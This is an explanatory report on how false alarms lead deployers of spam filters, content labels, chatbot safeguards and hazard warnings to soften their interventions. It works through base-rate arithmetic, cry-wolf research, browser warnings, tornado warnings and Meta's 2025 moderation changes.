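# How false alarms push safety interventions toward vaguer and weaker forms

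## What a false alarm is, and why rare harms produce so many

A false alarm, or false positive, is an intervention triggered by something harmless. In 2024 Instagram put the label "Made with AI" on a real photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul after an AI tool in Photoshop had removed a speck of dust from it. PetaPixel, a photography news site, described the case in *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* and found that other retouching tools removed the same speck without triggering the label.

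Spam filters, content labels, chatbot refusals and the classifiers that guard AI models all rely on software that looks for signs of something unwanted and triggers an action when it finds them. (A classifier is an automated system that sorts content into categories, here usually allowed and not allowed.) Sometimes the signs are misleading, and the people affected complain. The deployer, meaning the company or body that runs the system and decides what happens when it detects something, can respond by making the detector more accurate. It can also leave the detector alone and soften the action, for example by labeling content instead of deleting it, or by changing a notice from "contains" to "may contain". Softening the action is often cheaper and sometimes right, but judging when it is right takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

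### The four outcomes

A case is either harmful or harmless, and a detector either fires on it or does not. That gives four outcomes, and PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) happens to contain an example of each. An image from the generator DALL-E got the label, which is a hit. An image from Stable Diffusion, also a generator, went up without it, which is a miss. A film photograph with one retouched speck got the label: a false alarm. Retouching with the Spot Healing Brush, a conventional tool, brought no label, and rightly so; statisticians call that a true negative. ("Harmful" is shorthand here for whatever the deployer wants to find. An AI-generated astronaut harms nobody.)

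The false alarm in that list is debatable. The label on the film photograph was correct if "Made with AI" means only that someone used an AI tool on the file, but wrong if it means that AI produced the picture. Whether an alarm is false depends partly on what the alarm means, and a deployer can change that meaning without changing the detector.

Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or a no, and the system acts when the score is above a set threshold. Google's introductory lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

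Four rates describe how well such an arrangement works:

- The **hit rate** is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. Engineers also call it recall.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

Someone deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know the detector's precision. When harm is rare, a detector with a high hit rate can still have very low precision.

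### A million messages

In an invented example, a service carries 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones sounds good.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 1% false alarm rate applies to 999,900 harmless messages, so it produces 9,999 false alarms alongside the 95 hits. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.94%.

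Suppose the engineers then cut the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%. About 1,000 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 95 in 1,095, still only about 8.7%. Raising the hit rate instead would barely improve precision. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, a detector that caught all 100 harmful messages would have a precision of 0.99%.

In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false positive rate *f*:

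precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is very small, most flags fall on harmless cases unless *f* is very small too. For half of all flags to be right, *f* has to be roughly *b* times *h*, which in this example is about 1 in 10,500. A detector for something that appears in one of every ten thousand messages must therefore flag harmless messages even more rarely than that, or most of its alarms will be false.

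Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson assumes a small installation that each day logs a million records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every trace, its false positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate, much more than the hit rate, limits what intrusion detection can do.

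A base rate of 100 in a million is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, the same rate, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the higher rate, the invented detector's precision would be about 4.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that to find a useful share of such conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives". It also warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably, so the deployer may not know the base rate very well.

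Test results can make a detector look much better than this, because developers often test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. The invented detector would have a precision of 99% on such a set. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), addresses this by recalculating precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the pessimistic ends of its margins of error. This caution is sensible because a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless test cases may still have a true false positive rate of around 1%, the rate that produced 9,999 errors in the table. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the invented detector handles 99.0% of messages correctly, while software that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

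The phrase "false alarm rate" is confusing because people use it both for the share of harmless cases flagged and for the share of flags that are wrong. Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill* describes a dispute over European plans to scan private messages for grooming, the sexual approach of adults to children. The European Commission applied a false alarm rate of 10% to one million grooming messages and got a manageable 100,000 false alarms. The researchers Anderson and Gilbert objected that Europeans send 10 billion text messages a day, and 10% of those is a billion. The Commission's figure would be right if the scanner flagged a million messages and a tenth of those flags were wrong. If the 10% is instead the share of harmless messages flagged, which is what this report means by a false positive rate, it applies to nearly all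 10 billion.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group critical of scanning for child abuse images, Irish police confirmed that 852 of the referrals they received from the US clearinghouse for such images were abuse material. That was 20.3% of the total. An unconfirmed referral is not always a proven mistake, but with about a fifth confirmed, the referrals take up a lot of police time and put many people under suspicion.

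Base rates also depend on where the deployer looks, as Wilde (2026) points out in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*. Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested classifiers on material that police had already seized from suspects, and found false positive rates of 5% to 7%. The prosecutors could accept those rates because they were searching a small, suspicious collection and worried more about misses than false alarms. A 6% rate on the million messages would mean some 60,000 false alarms. Wilde adds that nobody can establish the error rate in advance for abuse images that haven't been catalogued, because there are no known answers to check the results against, and better engineering can't change that.

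### Moving the threshold, or improving the detector

A deployer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap, so a higher threshold also lets more harm through. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with breast X-rays. If doctors follow up whenever the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 2%, they might find 95% of cancers and falsely flag 50% of healthy women. If they raise the threshold to 5% for the same X-rays, they might falsely flag only 20% of healthy women but find only 80% of cancers.

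Because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, the lenient threshold adds many more false alarms than detected cancers. If 100 of 10,000 women have cancer (an assumed base rate), it finds 15 more cancers and falsely flags 2,970 more healthy women. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

If doctors combine the X-ray with other information that separates sick patients from healthy ones, the two sets of scores overlap less, and false alarms and misses can both fall. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), a popular article by the same three psychologists, plots the hit rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the deployer to a different point on the same curve. A more accurate detector has a different curve, with more hits at any given rate of false alarms.

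*Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a detector of that name for harmful requests to AI models and harmful replies from them. The researchers compared detectors by giving each the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe requests. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, and the next best caught 66.1%. A DeepSeek model almost matched Iris on a standard summary score, 88.5% against 88.8%, but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. The paper explains that when a detector's scores bunch near 0 or 1, there is little room to adjust the threshold, and raising it far enough to meet the limit means missing many real violations.

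### What happens when the detector fires

Better detection takes work, and when harms are rare, most alarms may still be false even with a much better detector. The deployer can instead change the action taken on an alarm. In *Content Moderation Remedies*, Goldman describes dozens of measures that internet services have used besides removing something or leaving it up, the two options that public argument tends to consider. According to Princeton CITP's *Choosing Between Content Moderation Interventions*, Goldman favours a wider choice partly because it avoids the collateral damage of overbroad remedies. Seven forms are enough here, from the strongest to the weakest.

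| Form | What the deployer does | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or block | Removes the item or refuses the request | The whole item or answer |
| Fallback | Passes the request to a weaker service | A poorer answer |
| Quarantine | Moves the item out of the way | Delay, or loss if nobody looks there |
| Prominent warning | Puts a notice where people cannot miss it | Suspicion, perhaps an extra click |
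| Discreet label | Adds a small tag | Mild suspicion |
| Note behind a menu | Shows the information only to those who open the menu | Almost nothing |
| Nothing | Lets the item through unmarked | Nothing |

The order is rough, since a researcher may well prefer a delayed answer to a poor one. A deployer can also combine forms. Swets and colleagues note that two or three thresholds can sit on the same scale, each with its own action, so that a deployer can block near-certain cases and label doubtful ones. The choice also depends on how serious the harm is. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives on biology questions to its AI model Fable 5, and sent those requests to a less capable model, because misuse could be catastrophic.

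A move down the table is a weakening, because the new action constrains people less. Suppose the service with the million messages stops deleting flagged messages and labels them "Harmful" instead. The detector still flags 9,999 harmless messages, though their senders are much better off. The 95 harmful messages it flags now reach their recipients too, with the label attached. The number of errors is unchanged, but each false alarm does less damage and each hit prevents less harm.

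A statement becomes vaguer when its wording or display is changed to claim less, so that it fits more situations. The label "Harmful" is false for 9,999 of the 10,094 messages that carry it. "May be harmful" is false for none of them, because it fits both harmful and harmless messages. Changing the label therefore removes every false statement without correcting any decision about which messages to flag. A flagged message is still about 94 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but nobody could work that out from "may". A label reading "About 1 in 100 messages with this mark is harmful" would convey just as much uncertainty and give the reader much more information.

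Interventions often become weaker and vaguer at the same time, but one change can happen without the other. Moving an email to a spam folder is a mild action with a blunt label. A chatbot that refuses a request without giving a reason takes a strong action but is vague about why.

Either change becomes dilution when the deployer adopts it in place of better detection. Outsiders can't easily spot dilution, because it depends on what the deployer could have done and didn't. At a precision below 1%, deleting 10,094 messages to stop 95 harmful ones is hard to defend unless the harm is grave, and the label "Harmful" is nearly always wrong, so a softer action or label fits the evidence better. But the evidence is seldom equally weak for every flagged message. Softening the treatment of all of them includes the few that score 0.99, and it removes much of the pressure to build a detector with fewer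 errors.

Softening an alarm can be a fair response to uncertain evidence, or it can merely hide the errors. Complaints are a poor guide to which has happened, since they are likely to fall in both cases. It is more helpful to compare the hit rate and the false positive rate before and after the change, and to check whether people who encounter the new alarm can still tell how seriously to take it.

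## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

Software can delete a message without anyone's cooperation, but a label, warning page or siren prevents harm only if people pay attention to it, and they may already have seen many false alarms. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false. Experimenters can produce it fairly easily in the laboratory. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed, and some apparent distrust of warnings may have other causes.

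Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, reported experiments on how false alarms affect the credibility of later warnings. The experiments dealt with the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and people's chances of protecting themselves. Breznitz also tried to restore lost credibility by explaining what had caused a false alarm. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on hazard warnings, similarly recommends that the agencies that issue them be open, to limit scepticism.

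In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task that required concentration and hand control, and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the proportion of alarms that they expected to be true. The rest answered either all of them or none.

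The majority answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If three-quarters of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers three-quarters of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When missing an emergency is far worse than responding to a false alarm, it can make sense to answer every alarm even if only a quarter are true, because answering only a quarter of them at random would miss three-quarters of the real emergencies.

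### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two ways an alarm influences people. Compliance is the tendency to do what the alarm calls for when it sounds, as when a household leaves the building because the smoke alarm goes off. Reliance is the tendency to do nothing while the alarm is silent, as when a household goes on sleeping because the smoke alarm is quiet.

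In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the share of flags that are right, and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are right. The hypothetical detector in the previous section has a precision below 1%, but only 5 of its 989,906 silences are wrong, so a perfectly rational user would doubt its flags and trust its silences.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people manage this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, the technical report behind a 2007 article. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms with different error patterns over 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. The researchers told the students in advance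 which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same task, no alarm) |
| Always right | 40 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 56% | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose alarm tended to miss problems still reacted at once when it sounded, because they knew it would be right. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took longer to react than people with no alarm, apparently because they stopped to check the gauge before they believed it. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms as real.

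The false-alarm-prone device never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. More surprisingly, they did worse on the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm, even on trials when their alarm stayed silent. False alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance, whereas misses appeared to reduce only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so conspicuous, and often so annoying, that people conclude the device is bad in general. They also allow for more mundane explanations, such as the number of interruptions.

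The groups were small, about eight students each, and the two imperfect alarms did not differ significantly in how much they harmed the joystick task. But unlike field researchers, the experimenters set the error rates themselves, so they could trace a difference between groups to the kind of error the alarm made. The experiment was less realistic, though, because nobody was in danger and half of the trials contained a real failure, a far higher base rate than in content filtering or storm forecasting. Laboratory participants also ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them against the underlying information, although how busy they are makes a difference. People who see a label on a photograph usually have no such information.

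### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio. A ratio of 75% means a precision of 25%, the lowest level that Bliss and colleagues used.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regional differences in the false-alarm ratio to model casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, after allowing for the frequency and intensity of tornadoes and the length of advance warning. Later researchers summarized the pair's casualty work as showing 29% to 40% more casualties where the ratio is high. This suggests that false alarms lead to deaths by making people disbelieve warnings, but that explanation remains an inference because casualty records don't include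 whether the victims heard a warning, believed it or tried to shelter.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of a tornado or tornado warning in their area. They completed 804 interviews about 17 events and compared what people had done with their county's actual false alarm ratio over three years.

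People knew very little about their local false alarm ratio. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), almost 65% rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2, although most of the counties had actual ratios above 50%. In the main statistical model, the actual ratio predicted people's behavior but not their perception of the ratio, and their perception did not predict their behavior. According to the model's coefficients, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

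It is hard to see how false alarms that people do not report noticing could make them distrust warnings. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to put a number on it. Or the counties may have differed in some other way. Everyone interviewed about an event had lived through the same storm in a county with the same false-alarm ratio, so the comparison depends more on the 17 places than on the 804 people. The figures could be the same if the storms in high-ratio counties happened to look less threatening. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result, and only 11% of the phone numbers they sampled led to an interview.

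A larger survey found no such link. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states online in the summer of 2016. The actual false-alarm ratio in participants' counties averaged about 87%, but participants put it at 39%. The actual ratio did not correlate with the perceived one, nor did it predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

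This survey is a weak test of how false alarms affect people, because it compares people who have all seen mostly false alarms. Almost a third of the participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, and many others lived in counties with ratios nearly as high. The average county had received only about a dozen warnings in that time, so the ratios are also rough. The odd result on perception may arise because people who take tornadoes seriously both act on warnings and remember the false ones.

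Still, the answers suggest why tornado warnings might remain effective despite so many false alarms. When Lim and colleagues asked how people felt after a false alarm, they reported much more relief and gratitude than under a warning, and about as much anger. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would also be more critical of them. In the telephone survey, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then failed to develop, while 35% described it as a warning given without good cause. People can still see a tornado warning as reasonable when the storm passes two miles away, but a photographer who finds an AI label on a picture they know is real cannot excuse the error in the same way.

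The two surveys had conflicting results, and neither is strong enough to outweigh the other. The casualty research suggests the effect is real, but the surveys make it doubtful that conscious distrust explains it. Other work that Lim and colleagues review is equally mixed. In one experiment, fewer false alarms made no significant difference to compliance with winter weather warnings, but in another survey, people who perceived more tornado false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

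### Clicking through, and overriding

Computers can record far more responses to warnings than telephone surveys can. In 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how users who had agreed to share such data responded to more than 25 million security warnings. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
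| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Contrary to the common belief that nobody reads them, people heeded most of these warnings, except Chrome's certificate warning. A certificate is a file that a website uses to prove its identity, and warnings about it often result from an administrator's carelessness rather than an attack. An earlier check found that about 20% of the thousand most popular sites offering secure connections triggered a warning for this reason. So users most often overrode the kind of warning that was notorious for false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect would predict.

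But Firefox users saw warnings about the same kind of fault and clicked through less than half as often. Part of the gap arose because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again. If someone turned back from one site with a bad certificate and visited another nine times despite the warning, Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine in ten (90%). Chrome also refused to let users past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so unimportant sites made up more of its figures. The warning's design mattered too. After Google redesigned it in 2014, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

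In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt examined how long a browser should remember a user's decision to override a warning, and found four different policies among eight major browsers. They point out that repeating a warning the user already believes is a false alarm undermines trust in the browser without making anyone safer.

These click-through rates don't show how many users made a mistake, because the browsers didn't record whether the site was dangerous, and a user who ignores a false alarm has judged correctly. The same problem affects research on hospital prescribing software, which alerts doctors to drugs that may interact badly. Doctors commonly override most of these alerts, and people often cite this as proof of "alert fatigue". But if 90 of 100 alerts concern combinations that the doctor has chosen for good reason and is monitoring, a doctor who overrides exactly those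 90 has judged every alert correctly. Another who overrides 90 at random will, on average, dismiss 9 of the 10 that mattered. Both have an override rate of 90%, so the rate means little without a review of which alerts deserved a response.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. People gave many reasons for obeying or ignoring the warnings. These reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure explained the bad decisions.

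### Habituation and distrust

People may ignore an alarm because they distrust it, having found that it is usually wrong or at least believing that it has made errors. They may also stop noticing it through habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, which can happen even when the alarm is never wrong. For example, frequent flyers stop noticing the aircraft safety announcement, although it is accurate every time.

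In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured how people habituated to security warnings over a five-day working week. Participants viewed the warnings repeatedly in a brain scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week. According to the researchers, the brain forms a mental model of a familiar sight, and when a new warning matches that model, people rely on it and look less closely at the warning itself. In an earlier experiment that they review, only 14% of users immediately noticed a change to the text of a dialog box after seeing the box many times in quick succession.

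The researchers also showed some participants warnings whose appearance kept changing, with a different background color, a symbol or a small movement. Attention to these warnings fell much less. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps, people who saw the standard design heeded it less over time, while the decline was considerably smaller among those who saw the changing design. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't make it more accurate, so distrust of its accuracy cannot easily explain the difference.

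Field data seldom separate causes this cleanly. In Chrome's figures from 2013, the most common certificate error was also the one users clicked through most often (82% of the time, against 57% for expired certificates) and fastest. Repetition could have dulled their attention, or they could have learned that this error was nearly always harmless. The survey by Malkin and Egelman suggests that habituation, though real, was not the main reason people ignored browser warnings a few years later.

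The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Varying a warning's appearance can make people notice it again, but someone who remembers its last twenty mistakes may still dismiss it. Greater accuracy should reduce distrust, but people will still stop noticing a perfectly accurate alarm if it sounds all day. Cutting the number of false alarms helps with both problems.

### Ignored alarms and the deployer

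Most complaints to a deployer come from people whose messages, pictures or requests the system has wrongly flagged. The cry-wolf effect occurs among the people who see the flags, and those who have stopped paying attention to them have little reason to complain. A deployer that watches only complaints can therefore miss the effect entirely. Softening the action may even make the effect worse. Once the service with a million messages labels flagged items instead of deleting them, recipients also see every false alarm, and the system's usefulness depends on how they react.

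If recipients behaved like the students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, they would act on flags in proportion to precision. The number of harmful messages they acted on would then be the number of hits multiplied by the precision, which for the invented detector is 95 × 0.0094, or about one. If a higher threshold left only 55 hits but cut the false alarms from 9,999 to 60, precision would rise to 48% and recipients would act on about 26 harmful messages, even though the detector would miss 45 instead of 5. The figure of one is a guess, because the students never faced alarms that were true only 1% of the time. If recipients acted on every flag whatever the precision, the higher threshold would lead them to act on 40 fewer harmful messages.

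The US National Weather Service made this kind of trade after the deadly tornadoes of 2011, when it concentrated on reducing false alarms. The false alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance, and the average warning time dropped from 15 minutes in 2011 to 8 in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, a television forecaster in Alabama, told the newspaper that losing "a little lead-time" was acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how many more people take shelter when warnings are more often right, and researchers do not yet have a reliable figure for that.

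## Why softening is the cheapest repair for a deployer

The Weather Service reduced its false alarms by becoming more selective about when to warn. A deployer can do the same, or it can keep every flag and respond more mildly to each one. The second option appeals even to deployers with good intentions, because a mild action can be worth taking on evidence too weak to justify a severe one.

### How accurate a flag has to be

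Suppose that a share *q* of flags is right, so that *q* is the detector's precision. Acting on a right flag brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a wrong one does harm *H*, measured in the same units. The average gain per flag is then *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*, which is positive when

*q* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The hypothetical detector in the million-message example produced 95 hits and about 1,000 false alarms after its false positive rate fell to 0.1%, so its precision was 8.7%. The benefits and harms below are also hypothetical.

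| Action | *B* | *H* | Precision needed | Net result of 1,095 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 100 | 20 | 16.7% | −10,500 |
| Label that people heed | 10 | 0.5 | 4.8% | +450 |
| Label that people ignore | 1 | 0.2 | 16.7% | −105 |

A correct block does five times as much good as a wrong block does harm, but wrong blocks outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one, so blocking does more harm than good overall. The label does a tenth as much good as a block when it is right and a fortieth as much harm when it is wrong, so its total good easily exceeds its total harm.

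A milder label lowers the bar only if it reduces the ratio of *H* to *B*. Readers could easily learn to ignore the label, in which case it would do little harm and even less good, and the bar would return to 16.7%. Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, note that studies have found informational labels on news probably have only a small effect on readers' perceptions.

An action can also pass the test without being the best one available. If engineers cut the false alarms from 1,000 to 200 and kept all 95 hits, blocking would bring a net gain of 5,500 and labeling only 850. But labeling turns a loss into a small gain immediately, which gives the deployer less reason to improve the detector.

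Several actions may be proportionate to the same violation (*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, 2026), which leaves room to choose a gentler one. Engineers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have made a good case for having more actions available, since improving a detector is "difficult and time-consuming". A softer action, such as a puzzle that people solve more easily than software does, lets the service act on doubtful cases. In *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), Wilson, Goh and colleagues tested this on scraping, the automated copying of users' data. Instagram's existing rule disabled an account if its detector score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. The new system chose among nine options, including a puzzle, a warning and a code sent by text message. In a two-week trial with about 546,000 accounts in each group, scraping was 59% lower under the new system,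 and users were active on slightly more days. On Facebook, where the existing rules were more sophisticated, the reduction was 4.5%.

In this trial the wider choice of actions stopped more abuse, so it did not weaken enforcement. But Meta could count scraping in its logs and notice when an action stopped working. One new warning, which users had to acknowledge before continuing, cut scraping by 15% in its first trial. A month later the system used it in 4% of cases, down from 13%, because some scrapers had resumed almost immediately after seeing it. A service that labels photographs has no comparable log of which readers the pictures misled.

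### What the repairs cost

A deployer with too many false alarms has at least seven possible repairs. The times in this table are rough estimates for a large online service that already has the necessary tools.

| Repair | Main cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Engineers, examples to learn from, testing | Months or years |
| Higher threshold | More misses | Days |
| Narrower scope | No protection in the areas dropped | Days |
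| Milder action | Each hit prevents less harm | Days or weeks |
| Vaguer wording | Readers learn less | Days |
| Hiding the intervention | People who need it may not find it | Days or weeks |
| Exempting trusted users | Misses among those users, and the work of deciding whom to trust | Weeks |

Meta's experience fits the contrast between the first row and the rest. In early 2025 the company set out to remove less content by mistake in the United States. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it took the automated systems that made too many mistakes offline while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It also gave some classifiers additional signals to improve their accuracy. All this happened within about a quarter. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said that newer AI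 models were detecting violations more accurately in tests, and that it would move to them "over the next few years".

Making the wording vaguer is especially easy because it leaves the detector unchanged, so no metric on the engineers' dashboards gets worse. Hiding or removing a notice is similarly easy, as when OpenAI removed some of the warnings in ChatGPT.

The deployer pays for better detection from its own budget. A higher threshold mainly harms people who receive the harmful messages it lets through, and a vague label harms readers who would have used a clear one, but few people in either group will realize this.

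### Who complains

When a service blocks a harmless message, the sender usually finds out, and knows better than anyone that it was harmless. Someone who receives a fraudulent message that the filter missed may not recognize the fraud or know that there was a filter. Similarly, a photographer will notice a wrong AI label on their picture, but a reader who believes an unlabeled fake won't know to report it.

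The deployer also has commercial reasons to listen to users who were wrongly flagged. Wilson and colleagues include the staff needed to process appeals and the users who leave because of enforcement among the costs that an anti-abuse system must keep within a budget. Their experiments counted bug reports as a sign of mistaken enforcement, but fewer than three in every thousand accounts studied filed one, so the number depends heavily on who bothers to complain.

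Some complaints arise without any error, because people whom the system has rightly flagged may still object and the public often disagrees about which action is right. Atreja and colleagues had 54 people rate each of 368 news articles, many of them from dubious sites. On 146 of the articles, between 30% and 70% of the raters wanted the platform to add a label. Whatever a platform does with those articles, a large minority will think it has made a mistake.

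People sometimes notice misses. A politician who receives a death threat on Facebook knows that the filter failed, but can't tell from one threat how many others got through. Finding that out requires collecting and checking a great many messages.

### Meta's change of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive announced a broad change to how the company polices content, which he presented as a return to free expression (Zuckerberg, 2025, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*). Meta would continue to search for illegal material and severe violations itself, but would rely more on users to report less severe ones. It would also require more confidence that content broke the rules before removing it.

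Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. That is a precision of 80% to 90%, far higher than the invented detector's. At 80%, removal does more good than harm overall unless a wrong removal does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. At 90%, the harm would have to be more than nine times the good. So the average removal probably did more good than harm, and the argument for softening depends on systems with much lower precision or on violations so minor that removal achieves little. Meta's decisions to audit its systems to find the most error-prone ones and to step back from less severe violations are consistent with that argument.

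Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. These figures measure the number of mistakes, and Meta was also taking down less content overall, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out. A company that removes half as much content at the same accuracy makes half as many mistakes.

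Precision is a better measure. Meta first published it for the third quarter of 2025, when it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Removals therefore seem to have become somewhat more accurate since December 2024, although the estimate for that month was rough and may not have covered the same actions.

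Meta also publishes the prevalence of rule-breaking content, its estimate of how much of what people see breaks the rules. In the first quarter after the announcement, prevalence hardly changed for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose more, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the company's other reports give these figures for Facebook:

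| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

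The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, but it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the softer approach. Meta estimates prevalence from samples that reviewers label, so a change in reviewers' training can raise the figure even if users see the same content as before. SMEX, a digital rights organization, made a related objection to the figures that stayed flat, noting that Meta had changed its rules as well as its enforcement, so some content that once counted as a violation no longer did.

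Outside researchers avoided that problem by applying one set of rules to both periods. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. CCDH collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of the House of Representatives, covering the six months before and after the change. It then used an AI system to find comments that likely violated Meta's current policies. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. Abusive comments of all kinds rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

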